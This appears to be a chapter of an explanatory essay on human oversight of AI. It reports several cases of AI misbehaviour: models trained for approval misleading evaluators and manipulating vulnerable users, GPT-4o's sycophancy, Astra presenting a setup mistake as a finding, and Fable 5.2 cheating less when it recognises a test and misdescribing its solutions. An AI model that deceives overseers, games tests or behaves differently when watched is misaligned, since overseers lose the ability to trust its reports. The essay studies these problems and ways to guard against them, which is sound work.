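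Before training, the reading model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards it argued consistently for the wrong answer and invented more plausible evidence. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so the students relied on a few tests of their own, and faulty programs often passed all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's program for the same problem passed 58% but usually failed the students' first test.

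When Wen and colleagues rewarded the models for being correct instead, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators much less. They also tried a detector based on a model's internal activity. It had almost perfectly recognised a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than guessing in this study.

The models behind these figures were small even for 2024, and evaluators with more time might have caught more mistakes. More seriously, other researchers reviewed the paper's code in 2025 and reported on the forum LessWrong that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and easy to game. When they fixed the bugs in one of the experiments, they did not find the original effect. The argument about approval and accuracy doesn't depend on this experiment, but it remains uncertain how often ordinary training misleads evaluators.

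In 2024 Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Spot checks could miss this, because an overseer who read a hundred conversations at random would see only about two with such users.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

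OpenAI had a similar problem with a commercial model in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o made ChatGPT noticeably sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please the user. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model flattered people and also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

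The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thinks this and several other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, the model did well on most of OpenAI's standard tests, including those of its behaviour. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and the small number of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about its tone and style. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy either, so it had to weigh the good results against a few testers' unease. It released the model and later said that this was the wrong decision.

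The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault because it measured whether the people being flattered liked the model. The thumbs-up signal, which had helped cause the problem, measured much the same thing. The experts had noticed something that the measurements didn't show, so the failure was partly in how the company used the experts' judgement.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, decided by Sunday that something was wrong, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It promised to test new models for sycophancy and to block a release over problems such as deception or unreliability, even when the measurements looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let some users volunteer to try models early. These changes were institutional, and OpenAI made them quickly because the flattery was obvious once millions of people were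 using the model. A subtler fault, such as slightly one-sided advice about medicines, could have lasted much longer.

Users' approval is a poor guide to whether personal advice is good for them. For *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), Myra Cheng and colleagues had people talk to an AI about their conflicts with others. Those who got a sycophantic AI became less willing to repair the conflict than those who got a less agreeable one. Yet they rated its answers as better, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again. The sycophantic AI mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which may be why its users were less willing to make up. A company that used these ratings as a reward would have trained its model to give the advice that made people less willing to repair their conflicts.

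### Developers who misjudged their own speed

Professionals can misjudge how useful AI is even in work they know well. In early 2025 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, ran a trial with 16 experienced developers working on their own open-source projects. For each of 246 tasks, it randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. Dubach (2026) reports that the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

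The developers in METR's study could see how long each task took, but not how long the same task would have taken without AI. Practice with AI doesn't give developers that comparison. A developer who used AI for every task would learn less about its effect than one who decided at random whether to use it for each task, the way METR assigned tasks in its study.

The slowdown is now out of date. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on a second METR trial, which began in August 2025. Ten developers from the first trial now took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, though both margins of error included no effect. As people come to depend on AI, it gets harder to measure how much it helps them. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because many developers no longer wanted to work without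 AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial for that reason, and those were likely to be the tasks where AI helped most.

Surveys avoid this difficulty but again rely on people to assess themselves. METR (2026) reported in May that people thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap between what people believed and what was measured. Their estimates may have been better calibrated or just more cautious, and nobody can tell which without measuring the true effect.

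METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a design that depends less on opinion. Participants all tried to speed up the same program for training a language model, and METR randomly assigned them one of two Claude models. Those with the newer model, Fable 5, needed about 4.4 hours to match what users of the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared only these two models, so it doesn't show how either group would have done without AI.

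Evaluators with better access to information may still be unsure what it shows. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to interpret it. Before the report was published, Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily judge METR's conclusions.

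### Answers that someone can check

Overseers learn much more about their mistakes when a question has a definite answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI models on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. A world expert in the area could solve a typical one in about a day or less. The researchers compared the models' numerical answers with solutions that experts had supplied. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50.

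The researchers initially marked several more of Astra's answers wrong. When they asked the experts to look again, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions, and in every such case Astra had been right. An overseer who trusted the experts would have marked correct answers wrong. The disagreement was useful because it concerned a number that both sides could recalculate. If an expert and Astra had made the same mistake, their answers would have matched and nobody would have had a reason to check them.

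Errors in answer keys are common enough to badly distort the results of physics tests. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) describes an expert audit of 202 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of difficult academic questions. The original grading had marked a model wrong on 98 of them. The experts attributed 86 of these results to faults in the test, four to grading errors, and only eight to the model. Leaving out the 86 faulty questions raised the average score of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol from 47% to 79%. Anyone training a model on the uncorrected test would often have penalised it for correct answers.

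*PHYRD* (2026), another test of physics research, points out that a correct final number can also come from a bad argument. It finds that giving models computing tools greatly reduced their calculation errors but left their conceptual errors at about the same level. Calculation errors are the kind that comparing numbers is most likely to catch.

### Work that needs judgement

Much of the work that overseers evaluate has no answer key. The research group Epoch AI therefore asked models to do some of its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and graded the results by the standard it applies to its employees. The best two models met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Work that met only 65% would still have been sent back for revision. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis,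 than at tasks that required judgement.

Checking an AI's figures against the data may not reveal its mistakes. In a small experiment on other AI models, Astra set their output limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities. To catch the mistake, an overseer would have had to ask why the runs failed, because the 22% figure was accurate.

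*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) repeated the exercise with newer models in November. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, although the two were almost level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A manager who relied on the index would have thought the choice between them hardly mattered. Benchmarks tend to use tasks that are easy to grade, so they can miss differences in work that is hard to grade.

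Epoch's staff could grade this work because they do it themselves and know what a good result looks like. Grading becomes harder as models take on work that few people can do. Chandra and colleagues think current models lack physicists' taste in choosing problems and tend to pursue details that a person would find dull. But they say this view rests on their own experience and conversations, and that other researchers may disagree. Physicists can't settle a disagreement about which problem is interesting by recalculating, as they can with the disputed physics solutions. They may need years to find out whether a line of research was worth following.

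### Models that recognise a test

Overseers also need a model to behave the same way in tests as it will in use. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the LessWrong writer peralice (2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task that offered an obvious way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a sentence saying that the task was part of a benchmark of AI behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it.

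This was a few days' work on one task, and peralice calls the results tentative. If the pattern is general, a model that suspects it is being tested will look more honest than it is, and overseers will learn less from tests about how it behaves outside them. More experience with the tests would not correct the error, because overseers would keep seeing good behaviour.

Even an experienced tester can believe the model over the evidence. When peralice ran a larger set of tests, the automatic grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's explanations, peralice assumed the grader was faulty. A closer look at the code showed that the grader was right and that Fable had described its solutions falsely. This mistake was discovered because the code could be checked, but when a model gives advice, there is no code to check.

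### Ways to help overseers

Overseers may be better placed to judge AI than a person chatting at home, who usually has to rely on unaided judgement. A company can control what overseers see, when they give their ratings and what tools they have.

Blind review, the simplest of these measures, prevents evaluators from favouring the model with the better reputation. But Wen and colleagues' evaluators did not know whether they were reading the trained or the untrained model, and the trained model's arguments still misled them. It might help more to have the evaluator work out her own answer before she sees the model's argument, because she would then know which of her opinions the model had changed.

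Evaluators could also wait to see how the advice turns out before rating it. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to give shopping advice, using ratings based on a simulated outcome of the advice rather than on first impressions. In a test with people, these chatbots were better at helping users get what they wanted than chatbots trained on immediate ratings, and users also gave them higher satisfaction scores. The method suits shopping because a buyer soon finds out whether her new television has the features she asked for. The outcome of pension advice may not be known until decades after the company has replaced the model. Simulating the outcome avoids that wait, but the ratings are then only as reliable as the simulation.

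Computer-checked proofs do the most to make persuasion irrelevant. A mathematician can write a proof in a formal language and have a program check every step, so the result doesn't depend on how confident or well written the argument is. AI has already solved famous open problems in mathematics, including the Navier–Stokes problem, for which OpenAI released a formal proof in September 2026. People still have to check that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve, but this is usually much less work than checking the proof. Ordinary software tests give weaker protection, since Wen and colleagues' programming model learned to write programs that passed a few simple tests but did not work.

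Overseers can also ask another AI to look for mistakes. In 2024 Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. Evaluators preferred the model's criticisms to those written by people 63% of the time for naturally occurring mistakes in ChatGPT's code. The model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers, but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones.

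An AI critic may also be biased. Epoch AI found that models preferred their own output to better work by people, so a company that let a model grade itself could get an inflated score. And if a second AI writes a persuasive criticism of a correct answer, the overseer again has to judge whether a persuasive AI is right. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had seldom tested such aids on subtle, misleading errors, which overseers most need help with.

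### Debates between AIs

In 2018 the AI researchers Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AIs argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that exposing a lie would be easier than defending one. If so, training AIs to win debates would make them more truthful, whereas training a single AI to win approval might only make it more convincing. Overseers would also hear an opponent answer back, as voters do in a contested election and listeners to Nazi radio did not.

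In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues tested whether a debate between two AIs helps a judge answer questions about a long story. The debaters could read the story, but the judge saw only their arguments and quotations, with software marking which quotations came from the story. Human judges chose the correct answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate. AI judges improved from 48% to 76%. More persuasive debaters also made judges more accurate, whereas we would fear that a single persuasive AI would make them less accurate.

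Samuel Arnesen and colleagues (2024) found a similar difference with AI judges. Training models to win debates made the judges more accurate, but training a model to persuade them without an opponent did not.

But debate's advantage depends on the task. In the story experiments, an honest debater could often win by quoting the right sentence, and the judge knew the quotation was real. In 2024, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried debates on a wider range of subjects, including mathematics and coding, with weaker AI models judging stronger ones. Debate worked better than hearing from one AI that might be arguing for the wrong answer. It also worked better than having the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text the judge lacked. On other subjects, it helped only sometimes. In an earlier experiment by Alicia Parrish and colleagues (2022), people who read short human-written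 debates about difficult passages did no better than people who read no arguments.

Debates between AIs have helped people judge some disputed facts. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 after hearing either two opposing AIs or a single AI adviser. Those who heard a debate were about ten percentage points more accurate. The gain was smaller for sceptics, who started out with more mistaken beliefs, than for people who already held mainstream views about the pandemic.

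Beth Barnes and Christiano found a harder problem when they studied debates between people in 2020. A dishonest debater could sometimes build a long argument in which every step looked plausible, and neither the judge nor the honest opponent could find the wrong one. The honest debater might know the conclusion was false but be unable to show why, leaving the judge with no way to choose between two confident experts. Later researchers have proposed rules to prevent this, but the proofs that these rules work depend on assumptions about which arguments an honest debater can produce, and real disputes may not satisfy them.
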